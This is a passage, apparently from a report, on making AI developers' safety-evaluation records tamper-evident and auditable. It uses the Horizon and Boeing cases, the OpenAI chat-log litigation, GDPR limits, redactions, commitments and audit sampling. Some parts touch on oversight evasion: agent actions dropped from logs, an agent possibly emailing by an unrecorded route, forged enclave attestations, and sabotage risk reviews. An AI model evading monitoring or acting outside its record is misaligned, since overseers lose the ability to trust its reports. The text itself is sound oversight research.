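The Post Office's failure to disclose problems it knew about was also a cause, and courts quashed convictions in 2021 largely because of it. The presumption made that failure more dangerous, since a court had little reason to examine the software unless the defence could already point to a fault.

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single act in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption for criminal cases, but the presumption was still in force when that consultation closed in April.

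A hash chain could have exposed later tampering with Horizon's accounts, but it would also have preserved the software's own errors. Fraser's two findings therefore call for different safeguards. A developer that wants a court to trust its test log should keep the list of known faults in its testing software, the error reports from each run, and the names of everyone who could change the results.

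### Events that nobody entered

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737-9 a few minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that the airline did not use as an exit. Nobody died, but seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

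Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a contractor could repair damaged rivets. Boeing's procedures required staff to create a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after they closed the plug. Nobody created one, so even the best possible seal on Boeing's records would have made no difference.

Investigators used other evidence to work out much of what had happened. Boeing did have records of the rivet repair, which the contractor could not have done with the plug closed. A photograph employees exchanged by text message showed the plug back in position with at least three bolts missing. The factory's security video might have shown who did the work, but the system had recorded over it by the time investigators asked for it.

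AI testing software can unintentionally leave events out of its records. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program for running AI agents, lost some of the model's attempted actions in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model tried to take several actions in one reply, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Every remaining entry was accurate, so a reader had no reason to suspect a gap.

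*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that better seals cannot reveal actions that were never recorded. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, an agent followed the rules throughout. In the other, it broke them once, and the company's software left that action out. An auditor who sees only what the company recorded has the same evidence in both cases, and so can never conclude that the agent followed the rules. Proving a violation is much easier, because a single reliable record of one is enough.

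### Making omissions harder

The simplest measure is for the testing software to number each run when it starts, before anybody knows the result. A log that jumps from run 17 to run 19 then needs an explanation. Beshane's program rejects a log with a missing number, even if all the other entries are intact. But numbering can't detect a run that someone started outside the system.

A test plan can go into the same numbered log. A developer may not want to publish a plan that describes hazardous questions, but it can publish the plan's hash before the test and show the plan itself to an auditor afterwards. Reuel and colleagues include hashes of private plans among the mechanisms that developers could report using when they can't release everything. With hashes alone, a developer could hash five different plans and later show only the one that suits the result. If the plans are numbered in the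 log, the auditor can see that there are four others and ask for them.

Automatic capture removes the need for a busy employee to remember the paperwork. In the Boeing case, a sensor could have logged every opening of the plug. An AI developer can route every request to the model through a single recording point. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that their recorder cannot record actions that bypass it. They suggest running the recording point on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, but they have not built this.

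A second witness is a separate person or system that keeps its own account. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the model and the software running it, then compared this ledger with the software's own record. The comparison identified exchanges missing from the software's record and invented entries that had no match in the ledger. In one set of tests, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, far better than any of the readers did.

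The witness has to be independent of whoever keeps the record. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed standard for evidence about AI decisions, points out that two different signing keys do not prove that two parties signed, because one party can hold both. If the same engineers administer the record system and the witness's system, they can alter both. The tested model should not have access to either system.

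Two records can disagree without anyone having hidden something. In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails to outsiders and the company's mail server lists four. The log may have dropped an entry, the agent may have found an unrecorded way to send email, or a person may have used the agent's account. To tell these cases apart, the company would need to record which program sent each message.

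Existing records of computing use can be checked against the log to find missing test runs. Suppose each run of the network test takes about 300 hours of chip time. The log lists four runs, or 1,200 hours, but the cloud provider billed the testing team for 1,500. The extra 300 hours might be a fifth run with an embarrassing score, or a week of fixing software faults, and someone should be able to explain them. The comparison works best for large tests, because a hundred laboratory questions may take only a few minutes, too little to notice in the total.

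Developers could also copy the rule that makes Certificate Transparency effective, which is that browsers can reject unlogged certificates. A developer's release system could similarly block customer access to any checkpoint that lacks a logged evaluation and a signed decision record. Staff would then have to create a record before a launch, though they could still fill it with empty phrases or leave out the tests that went badly.

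Objections need their own protection because an auditor can't detect a deleted objection from computing bills. When Tomas Berg enters his objection to the Heron launch, the system could give him a signed receipt containing the objection's hash and the time, similar to the signed timestamps in Certificate Transparency. If the entry later disappears from the log, Berg can use the receipt to prove that it was once there.

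## Protecting personal data, trade secrets and hazardous details

Berg can safely carry his receipt out of the building, because the hash does not reveal what he wrote. The record itself is more sensitive, because it contains his name and his criticism of the launch plan, the instructions two engineers spent three weeks refining, and 31 transcripts in which an AI agent broke into a network. If staff later investigate misuse of Heron, they will add customers' private conversations to it. A developer that keeps all this for years, in a form designed to resist deletion, has more to lose from a leak.

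Each kind of sensitive content needs its own rule.

| Content | What to collect | Who may see it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | Only those needed for a particular test or incident, with identifying details removed where possible | Staff assigned to the case, and auditors checking their work | On a date set at the start, unless a legal hold applies |
| Staff names and objections | The name and job behind each approval or objection, but nothing about private life | Decision-makers and investigators see names; most other readers see codes | With the decision record |
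| Commercial secrets | Whatever another team needs to repeat the test | Auditors, regulators and courts, under a duty of confidentiality | When the retention period ends |
| Details that would help an attacker | Whatever a reviewer needs to check the score, in as few copies as possible | A few named people, on a computer with no internet connection | Working copies within days; the original when the retention period ends |

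Some documents belong in two rows. If a customer asks Heron how to grow a dangerous virus, the conversation contains both personal data and hazardous details. The developer can remove the customer's identity on the earlier date and keep the dangerous text under the stricter access rule.

Replacing names with codes doesn't always hide who staff are. If only one engineer worked on the file-copying problem, readers could work out who "Engineer 7" is, so the developer may also have to describe the objection more generally in copies for outsiders. The original should keep Berg's name and exact words.

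The Illinois General Assembly gave some protection to employees who report dangers. A large developer must let safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them every month. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors each quarter, except anyone accused in a report. But the act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, while the rules on those reports are in Section 20, which may be a drafting error. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but an employee worried about disclosure might not want to rely on that.

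### What the GDPR allows a developer to keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified from it, including employees. It also applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and must erase or anonymise that data once it is no longer needed (storage limitation).

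The regulation does not set a number of years for keeping personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's privacy regulators, addresses long-lived records in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A company must erase personal data once the data has served its purpose and any legally required retention period has ended. It can't keep the data merely because its chosen technology makes deletion difficult.

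The AI Act's ten-year rule covers technical documentation, which rarely needs to identify a user, so it does not entitle a developer to keep every conversation for that long. Suppose testers use 500 real conversations to check whether Heron recognises someone planning an attack. They can replace the names, employers and places with invented ones before running the test. The developer can then keep the edited conversations as an exact record of what the model was asked, with much less risk to the customers.

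People can also ask a company to erase their data. Under Article 17, the company can refuse to the extent that it needs the data to comply with a duty in EU or national law, or to bring or defend legal claims. An American court order is not in itself a duty under EU law, so a developer sued in New York would probably rely on the exception for legal claims. That exception could easily cover the conversations of the person suing, but it is harder to apply to those of every other customer.

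A legal hold suspends routine deletion of material relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. Staff have to switch off automatic deletion for that material and should move it to storage that only a few people can open. When the case ends, they need to lift the hold and carry out the overdue deletions so that the material isn't kept indefinitely.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles in AI products, and other publishers later joined the litigation. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how it used their work. OpenAI normally removed chats from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting them, so some of the evidence was disappearing.

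At a hearing in January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, it had still not told her whether it would set those chats aside voluntarily. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

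The order was sweeping, and OpenAI was partly responsible for that. Nearly four months earlier, the judge had invited the company to suggest something narrower.

District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats* (Gülen, 2025). The parties later agreed to end the order, and OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats stopped on 26 September 2025. The company still had to keep the chats it had already set aside.

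The parties also disagreed about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that the Times originally wanted 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million and said it would need about 12 weeks to anonymise them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. It did not affect business customers, education customers or developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

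OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) argued in its objection of 24 November 2025 that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims about infringing answers, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant to those claims. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

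Wang refused to reconsider. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she considered the anonymised logs relevant and protected by several privacy safeguards. OpenAI (2025) objected again on 10 December, this time also challenging an order to give the conversations to a second group of plaintiffs. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Wang had already rejected OpenAI's proposal to run the search.

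A search that the defendant designs is hard to trust because it may miss the most damaging conversations. Irrelevant conversations are also useful because they show how rare the disputed ones are. An auditor investigating misuse of Heron would want a random sample for the same reasons.

However, OpenAI had grounds to worry about anonymisation. Both of its objections cite Paul Ohm's 2010 article *Broken Promises of Privacy*, which is about how often anonymisation fails. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of the users' names. Within days, New York Times reporters had identified one woman from her searches.

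Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She also ordered it to hand over parts of its president's journal, so employees' private notes about their work may not stay private.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a lawyer for several newspapers accuses the company of misrepresenting for two years whether it could search its training data and logs, and of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI's spokesperson calls the allegations "blatantly false" and says the publishers are invading the privacy of people unconnected to the case. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the publishers also claim about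 19 billion automatic redactions made the sample almost useless. If that is right, redactions meant to protect users also destroyed much of the evidence.

Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI opposed the sanctions request in August and denied violating a preservation order. The sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting in early November for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

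An AI developer can avoid much of this trouble by storing its safety evaluations separately from customers' conversations. The 200 transcripts from the Heron test contain no customer data, so a court could order the disclosure of all of them without invading anyone's privacy.

### Deleting content by destroying a key

If a log holds only the hashes of sensitive files, a developer can delete a file without breaking the chain. If the developer also encrypts the file, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable.

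Suppose a woman complains that someone used Heron to stalk her, and the developer saves the relevant conversation. The developer's software encrypts the text with a random key created for that conversation. The encrypted text goes into an ordinary file, and only the file's hash goes into the log. Two years later, the case is closed and nobody has a legal reason to keep the conversation. Staff destroy every copy of the key and then delete the encrypted file. The log still contains the same hash, so later entries pass verification.

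Erasing data by deleting its encryption key works only if each conversation or person has a separate key. If one key protects the whole archive, the developer can't erase one person's conversation without losing everyone else's. Even with separate keys, anyone who has already copied a key or the readable text can keep using that copy.

Destroying the key destroys the evidence, so the developer should require approval from two people, at least one of them outside the team whose work the file concerns. The approvers should check for legal holds and record in the log the date, the type of content, the reason for deletion and their names. Otherwise an auditor who finds a hash with no file can't tell whether the developer was protecting someone's privacy or hiding a bad result.

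The EDPB accepts that encrypted data is unintelligible once the key is gone, until someone breaks the encryption. But it treats encrypted personal data as personal data, and warns that even excellent encryption will eventually become obsolete. This is a good reason to delete the encrypted file as well as the key.

### Is the remaining hash personal data?

The answer depends partly on how the developer made the hash. Suppose the log contains a plain hash of the words "Objection by Tomas Berg". Someone with a list of the company's 3,000 employees could use a computer to put each name into the same phrase, hash it and check for a match, all in well under a second.

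The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string, called a salt, before calculating the hash. An outsider who doesn't know the salt can't test the 3,000 names. The EDPB considers even a salted hash personal data while the developer keeps the salt and the original. After the developer deletes them, nobody should be able to link the hash to the person if the salt was well chosen and never leaked.

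A cryptographic commitment can give stronger protection. It fixes a value without revealing it, so that the developer can disclose the value later but can't change it. In a toy version, a pass is 1 and a failure is 0. The developer picks a secret number, calculates

2^result × 3^secret

and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. A pass with the secret number 2 gives 2 × 9 = 18. A failure with the secret number 9 gives 19,683, which also leaves a remainder of 18. Someone who sees only the 18 can't tell which it was, however powerful their computer. In this toy version the developer could easily cheat by switching from one explanation to the other. With the enormous numbers used in practice, nobody knows a feasible way to find the second explanation.

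The EDPB says that once the company has deleted the original data and the secret, a commitment of this kind can no longer be used to recover or recognise the data. But its advice is not entirely consistent. It recommends keyed hashes and commitments when a company has to put something about a person on a blockchain, but later advises against registering hashed personal data there. Part of the guidance also does not apply to a blockchain that one company creates and controls for itself, as an AI developer might, although the EDPB thinks the safeguards could still be useful.

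The same hash may be personal data for one organisation and not for another. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the EU's highest court took this approach in *EDPS v SRB*. The test is whether the organisation has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. An auditor that receives one hash from the developer every evening probably has no such means, but the developer has them because it holds the files and salts.

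EU lawmakers may soon put this into the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. According to Lewis Silkin, that position would keep the definition of personal data and add an article on when data with disguised identities counts as personal. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports critics' fears that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether the law applied. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Until the law is settled, a cautious developer will treat the remaining hash as personal data and write down why it needs to keep the hash.

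### Trade secrets

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The EU's definition is similar. The instructions the engineers refined for Heron's network test would probably qualify, because a rival could use them to save three weeks of work.

It is less clear that the score of 15.5% is a trade secret. A competitor might find it useful, but the company may want to withhold it mainly to avoid embarrassment. If the company regularly publishes its reassuring scores, it will struggle to explain why a worrying one is a trade secret.

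A trade secret keeps its legal protection when its owner shows it to an auditor who has a duty to keep it confidential, because the owner is still taking reasonable steps to protect it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had given to a regulator, the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to protect it. But the company could reasonably expect the government to protect data submitted while the law promised confidentiality. An AI developer should therefore sign a confidentiality agreement with an auditor before the auditor opens the file, and mark the passages it considers secret.

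### Redactions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the unredacted text and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the information itself. Illinois uses almost identical wording, and New York's amended law follows the same model.

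None of these laws creates a procedure for an independent person to approve redactions before publication. Illinois allows some checking afterwards, because its auditors can see the unredacted versions of published documents and they examine compliance with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule. They could therefore report that a developer had removed a passage without a good reason.

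Article 78 of the EU's AI Act instead requires the authorities that receive information to protect trade secrets and other confidential material. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. A developer can therefore give the AI Office a fuller account than it would publish. The developer also has another reason to keep the original, because the AI Office must delete its copy once it is no longer needed.

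The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given the state's attorney general access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes SB 53 as the bill's streamlined successor.

Developers have good reasons to limit disclosure. Every extra copy of the 31 successful transcripts is another target for thieves, and an auditor's laptop may be easier to break into than the developer's own network. If the 200 tasks leak online, future models may also learn the answers during training, which would make their scores unreliable. Rooney Law, a firm quoted by Martinez (2025), describes California's disclosure rules as a clash between open governance and trade-secret protection.

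Critics suspect that companies also use secrecy to hide unfavourable facts. The copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft offers some support for this. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* describes filings, unsealed in September 2026, in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*, many of the underlying documents stayed sealed or redacted at the companies' request. Those documents are not safety records, and they may well contain real business secrets. But the unsealed passages were plainly embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies cared more about protecting secrets or avoiding embarrassment.

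A developer can make its redactions easier to trust by numbering them and publishing a list. One entry might read, "Redaction 14, three lines, method used to improve the agent's performance, trade secret." The auditor could then read a random sample of the redacted passages in full and report how many redactions were justified. The auditor could also ask whether the developer would have redacted the same sentence if the result had been good.

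### What an Illinois auditor can take away

Illinois developers can impose security rules on their auditors to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. They may limit notes and copies, require auditors to read documents on the company's premises, and stop them from taking material away. These limits are reasonable for transcripts of successful attacks. If a developer applied them to the minutes of every committee meeting, the auditor would have to write its report largely from memory.

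The auditor could object that a blanket ban on notes defeats the purpose of its right of access. A better arrangement would let the auditor keep a full working file in a locked room at the company and leave with only the file's hash. The auditor could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the file if a court later ordered the company to produce it.

Illinois officials may see even less than the auditor. The developer sends them a redacted copy of the audit report, and the act lets them request access to the report only "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The act exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently expected them to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general might get one through a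 subpoena or a lawsuit, but that would take time and give the developer a chance to contest disclosure.

It would be better to give regulators an express right of access to the full records, even though the public has little need to read the details of an attack. A regulator that sees only the extracts a developer chooses can't tell whether they leave out something important.

### A tiered access scheme

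The following scheme gives each reader of the Heron record enough to do its job.

| Reader | What it can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The score and its interval, the threshold, the problem of the nine crashes, the decision and its main reasons, and a list of redactions | None |
| Regulator | The full decision record and test method, with transcripts and staff names on request | Only officials who need the material for their work; public-records requests do not reach it |
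| Auditor | Everything relevant to the audit, including unredacted documents and the 200 transcripts | A confidentiality agreement; the most dangerous transcripts stay on the company's premises |
| Court | Whatever is relevant to the claim | An order limiting who may read it; the judge can examine disputed passages privately |

The auditor routinely sees more than the regulator because a small technical team can check the transcripts without spreading them across a government department. The regulator can still ask for anything it has a reason to see. California and Illinois already restrict reports on the internal use of models to officials with a specific need to know.

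The audit trail should record access by outside readers as well as staff. If a transcript leaks, the developer can start its investigation with the list of people who opened it. The trail also protects readers, since an auditor who never opened the transcript can prove that they didn't.

Readers need a way to challenge redactions they think are unjustified. A member of the public could complain to the regulator, which could have the auditor read the redacted passage and advise on whether to release it. The complainant would get an answer even if the passage stayed redacted.

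### Checking a result without seeing the content

Some technologies can reduce how much the auditor has to see. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed statement identifying the software it is running. A developer could load its secret model into an enclave, and an outside tester could load secret questions. The enclave would run the test and release only the score.

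OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in a small pilot with Anthropic and UK AISI. The pilot used a small public model and public biology questions in place of secret ones. It is evidence that the procedure can work, but not that it is practical for a frontier model running as an agent for hours.

The signed statement is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and forge such statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centre, so a sceptical auditor should ask to run the test on a neutral party's hardware.

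A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, suppose an agent attempts three tasks and the developer commits to each result, as in the earlier toy commitments.

| Task | Result | Secret number | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass (1) | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | Fail (0) | 4 | 12 |
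| 3 | Pass (1) | 3 | 8 |

The developer later announces that the agent passed two tasks and that the secret numbers add up to 9. An auditor multiplies the three commitments to get 1,728, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. The auditor also calculates 2^2 × 3^9 = 78,732, which leaves the same remainder. The total is consistent with the commitments, and the auditor hasn't learned which tasks the agent passed. For the network test, the same method could confirm a score of 31 out of 200 without revealing which attacks worked.

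A developer could cheat by entering −1 for one task to cancel out a pass. To rule this out, it must also prove that every hidden result is either 0 or 1, which requires a zero-knowledge proof. Such proofs take little compute for small calculations but, like a hash chain, they can't show that the results were true to begin with.

To close that gap, the developer would have to prove that the model produced the recorded replies. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) generated such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If the agent in the network test called its model 100 times on each of the 200 tasks, proving all 20,000 replies at 15 minutes each would take about 208 days on one machine, and a frontier model is probably far larger. Newer methods may be much faster, but the EDPB sensibly advises companies to test and validate zero-knowledge proofs before relying on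 them for privacy.

Spot checks would be more practical. The developer would commit to all 20,000 replies in its log, and the auditor would then choose 60 at random for proof. At 15 minutes each, this would take 15 hours. The auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified reply if the developer had falsified 5% of them, but only a 0.3% chance if it had falsified just the most important one.

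## Auditing the record

A spot check of 60 replies can show whether a model wrote them. A full audit also has to establish whether the developer recorded all its tests, reported them accurately and followed its own rules when making decisions. Suppose that in early 2028 an auditor investigates these questions at the company that makes Heron, covering everything the company did in 2027.

### Fixing the scope and finding the runs

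The auditor and the company first agree in writing on which claims she will check, for which models and dates, and against which version of the safety framework. She can check a specific claim, such as "In 2027 we finished the network test before giving any outsider access to a frontier model", but not a general one, such as "We take safety seriously".

If the scope is too narrow, an accurate finding can mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as representative of the whole. A developer usually has previews for partners, custom versions for customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the public version of Heron is well controlled and never learn that staff use an unfiltered one. She might also test a set-up that customers never receive. Her results may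 not apply to theirs, because a new tool or a looser filter can change the risk even if the model stays the same. The agreement should list every version in use and explain each exclusion.

Next the auditor needs a list of all evaluations and deployment decisions, and she should get it from someone other than the safety team, whose work she is checking. The cloud provider or finance department can list the computing jobs, and payments to outside testers reveal work done elsewhere. For decisions, she can use the release system's record of who gained access to each checkpoint. Training records help her find models the company withheld. Every large training run that finished should have led to a decision about the model, so a missing decision is a gap in the record.

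Suppose the safety team's log contains 612 evaluation runs, but the computing records show 618. Four of the extra six stopped within a minute, and one was an exercise for new staff. The sixth was a complete network test on 9 March 2027, the day before Ruth Hallam decided on Heron's release. The auditor should investigate that run before sampling the log, because the sample could not include it.

### Choosing what to examine

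Checking all 612 logged runs by hand would take too long, so the auditor picks some at random. She first defines a fault, for example a recorded score that does not follow from the transcripts. If 5% of the runs are faulty, the chance that one randomly chosen run is sound is 0.95. The chance that 59 are all sound is

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If an auditor checks 59 runs and finds no fault, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are faulty. If 5% or more were faulty, the chance of finding no fault in 59 runs would be below 0.05. With 58 runs, that chance could be as high as 0.051, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

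For any fault rate p, the number of clean runs she needs is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures are slightly cautious for a list of only 612 runs. They also assume that she notices every fault in the runs she checks. If she notices only four in five, she has about 91% confidence after 59 clean runs and needs 74 to get back to 95%. A single fault among the 59 raises the limit from 5% to just under 8%, and she shouldn't dismiss it as a one-off to keep the 5% figure.

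The company should commit to its list of files, for example by giving the auditor a hash of the list, before she draws the random numbers that select which files to check. It should then hand over the selected files immediately, so that nobody has time to tidy them.

If the only bad run was the one that justified Heron's release, a random sample of 59 has less than a 10% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore also choose some runs deliberately, such as those that scored near a threshold, those with excluded attempts, and the last tests before each release. She must report the results of these runs separately, because the 95% figure applies only to the random sample.

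An auditor should read every decision record. If a company made 30 major deployment decisions in 2027 and one was indefensible, reading ten records at random would give her a one-in-three chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, she would have to read 29. Reading all 30 would take 90 hours, at three hours each. Deployment decisions also differ too much for a sample to represent the rest.

### From a published claim to the transcripts and back

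Suppose Heron's system card gives a score of 15.5% on the network test. The auditor traces that figure to the report, then to the log, then to the 200 transcripts. She reads some of the transcripts to see whether she would score them the same way, and checks that the log's hash matches the one the company sent out at the time.

She then works in the other direction, picking transcripts at random from the company's storage, finding the result each one contributed to, and checking whether Hallam received that result before deciding. Working back from the published claim shows whether the evidence supports it, but starting from the transcripts is better for finding bad results that nobody reported. Financial auditors use the first method to catch sales that a company invented and the second to catch debts it left out.

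The auditor should also repeat a few tests on the saved checkpoint with the original settings. The scores will rarely match exactly. If the agent now passes 38 of the 200 tasks instead of 31, chance could easily explain the difference. If it passes 60, chance is very unlikely to explain it, and she should look for a change in the software, the grader or the amount of elicitation.

The auditor should interview the people who objected and some who have since left. She should speak to Tomas Berg without his managers present and ask what he remembers before showing him the record. Then she should ask him what is missing from it. If the records contain hardly any objections, she can choose several testers at random and ask whether they had concerns and whom they told.

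Her report should state what she examined, what she found and what could still be wrong. In this case she might write: "We read all 30 decision records and found no fault in 59 randomly chosen runs. The company could not explain an unlogged network test on 9 March, so we cannot conclude that Hallam saw all the relevant results." The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but not to choose the conclusion. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditing standards already allow. They also want each conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after the model is trained further.

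### Tests for internal auditors

An internal audit department can do much of this work throughout the year. Its staff are usually company employees, but they report to the board instead of the managers they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) matches types of evidence with tests an auditor could run. The table applies some of these tests to Heron.

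| Evidence | Test | Question about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Find cases where it stopped or substantially changed a decision | Did the framework restrict any release in 2027? |
| Board and committee minutes | Look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections | Did wider access wait for Berg's nine reruns? |
| Numerical risk limits | Compare them with actual decisions | Did any model score 20% or more and go out without the stronger filter? |
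| Saved model versions | Check cryptographically that the tested and released versions match | Are customers using heron-0302? |
| Unredacted reports of attacks on the safeguards | Check that repairs fix the cause as well as the particular prompt | Does the filter still block the request if a tester rewords it? |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Check that elicitation was rigorous | What did the two engineers have no time to try? |
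| Incident reports | Check that each incident led to a suitable response | Did Hallam reopen her decision after the hospital break-in? |

The first test is probably the most revealing. In the Heron example, the framework permitted all three options, so Hallam's cautious choice came from Berg's objection. If a framework changes no decision all year, every model may have been safe, or the thresholds may be too high to matter.

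Internal auditors separately examine whether a safeguard is well designed and whether it works in practice. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example in which a company's routine deletion removed key data before anyone could investigate an incident. The deletion schedule may have worked as intended, in which case the fault was in its design. They recommend keeping flagged conversations longer, perhaps for 90 days.

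In-house auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but their independence is open to doubt because the company employs them. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They found little evidence in late 2025 that existing outside checks went beyond particular models and security controls to cover developers' governance or compliance with their own frameworks.

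### Four levels of assurance

How much an outside auditor can conclude depends on her access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few private documents; company statements | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence of a dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
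| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; internal safety messages; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
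| 4. Very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs throughout; unannounced inspections | The company kept its commitments, even assuming it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The Heron audit is roughly at the second level. The auditor used computing records to find one unlogged run, but she can't rule out a test on computers she doesn't know about. At the first level, she would probably have missed the unlogged run because she would have relied largely on the company's own account.

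Higher levels also require more financial independence. Second-level auditors would have to disclose their terms, avoid depending on one client and wait before moving between the industry and audit work. From the third level up, someone other than the developer would pay the auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could reach the second level by the middle of that year. They gave early 2027 and late 2027 as possible dates for the two levels above it, if serious investment began soon.

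### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has tried parts of this procedure on Anthropic's reports about its own models. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model's autonomous actions contribute to a catastrophe, Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the first version, METR called the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places.

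A later review shows what an outsider can find by tracing a claim to its source. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating the company's research and so posed very little risk of that kind. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to Anthropic, none of them believed the model met the threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

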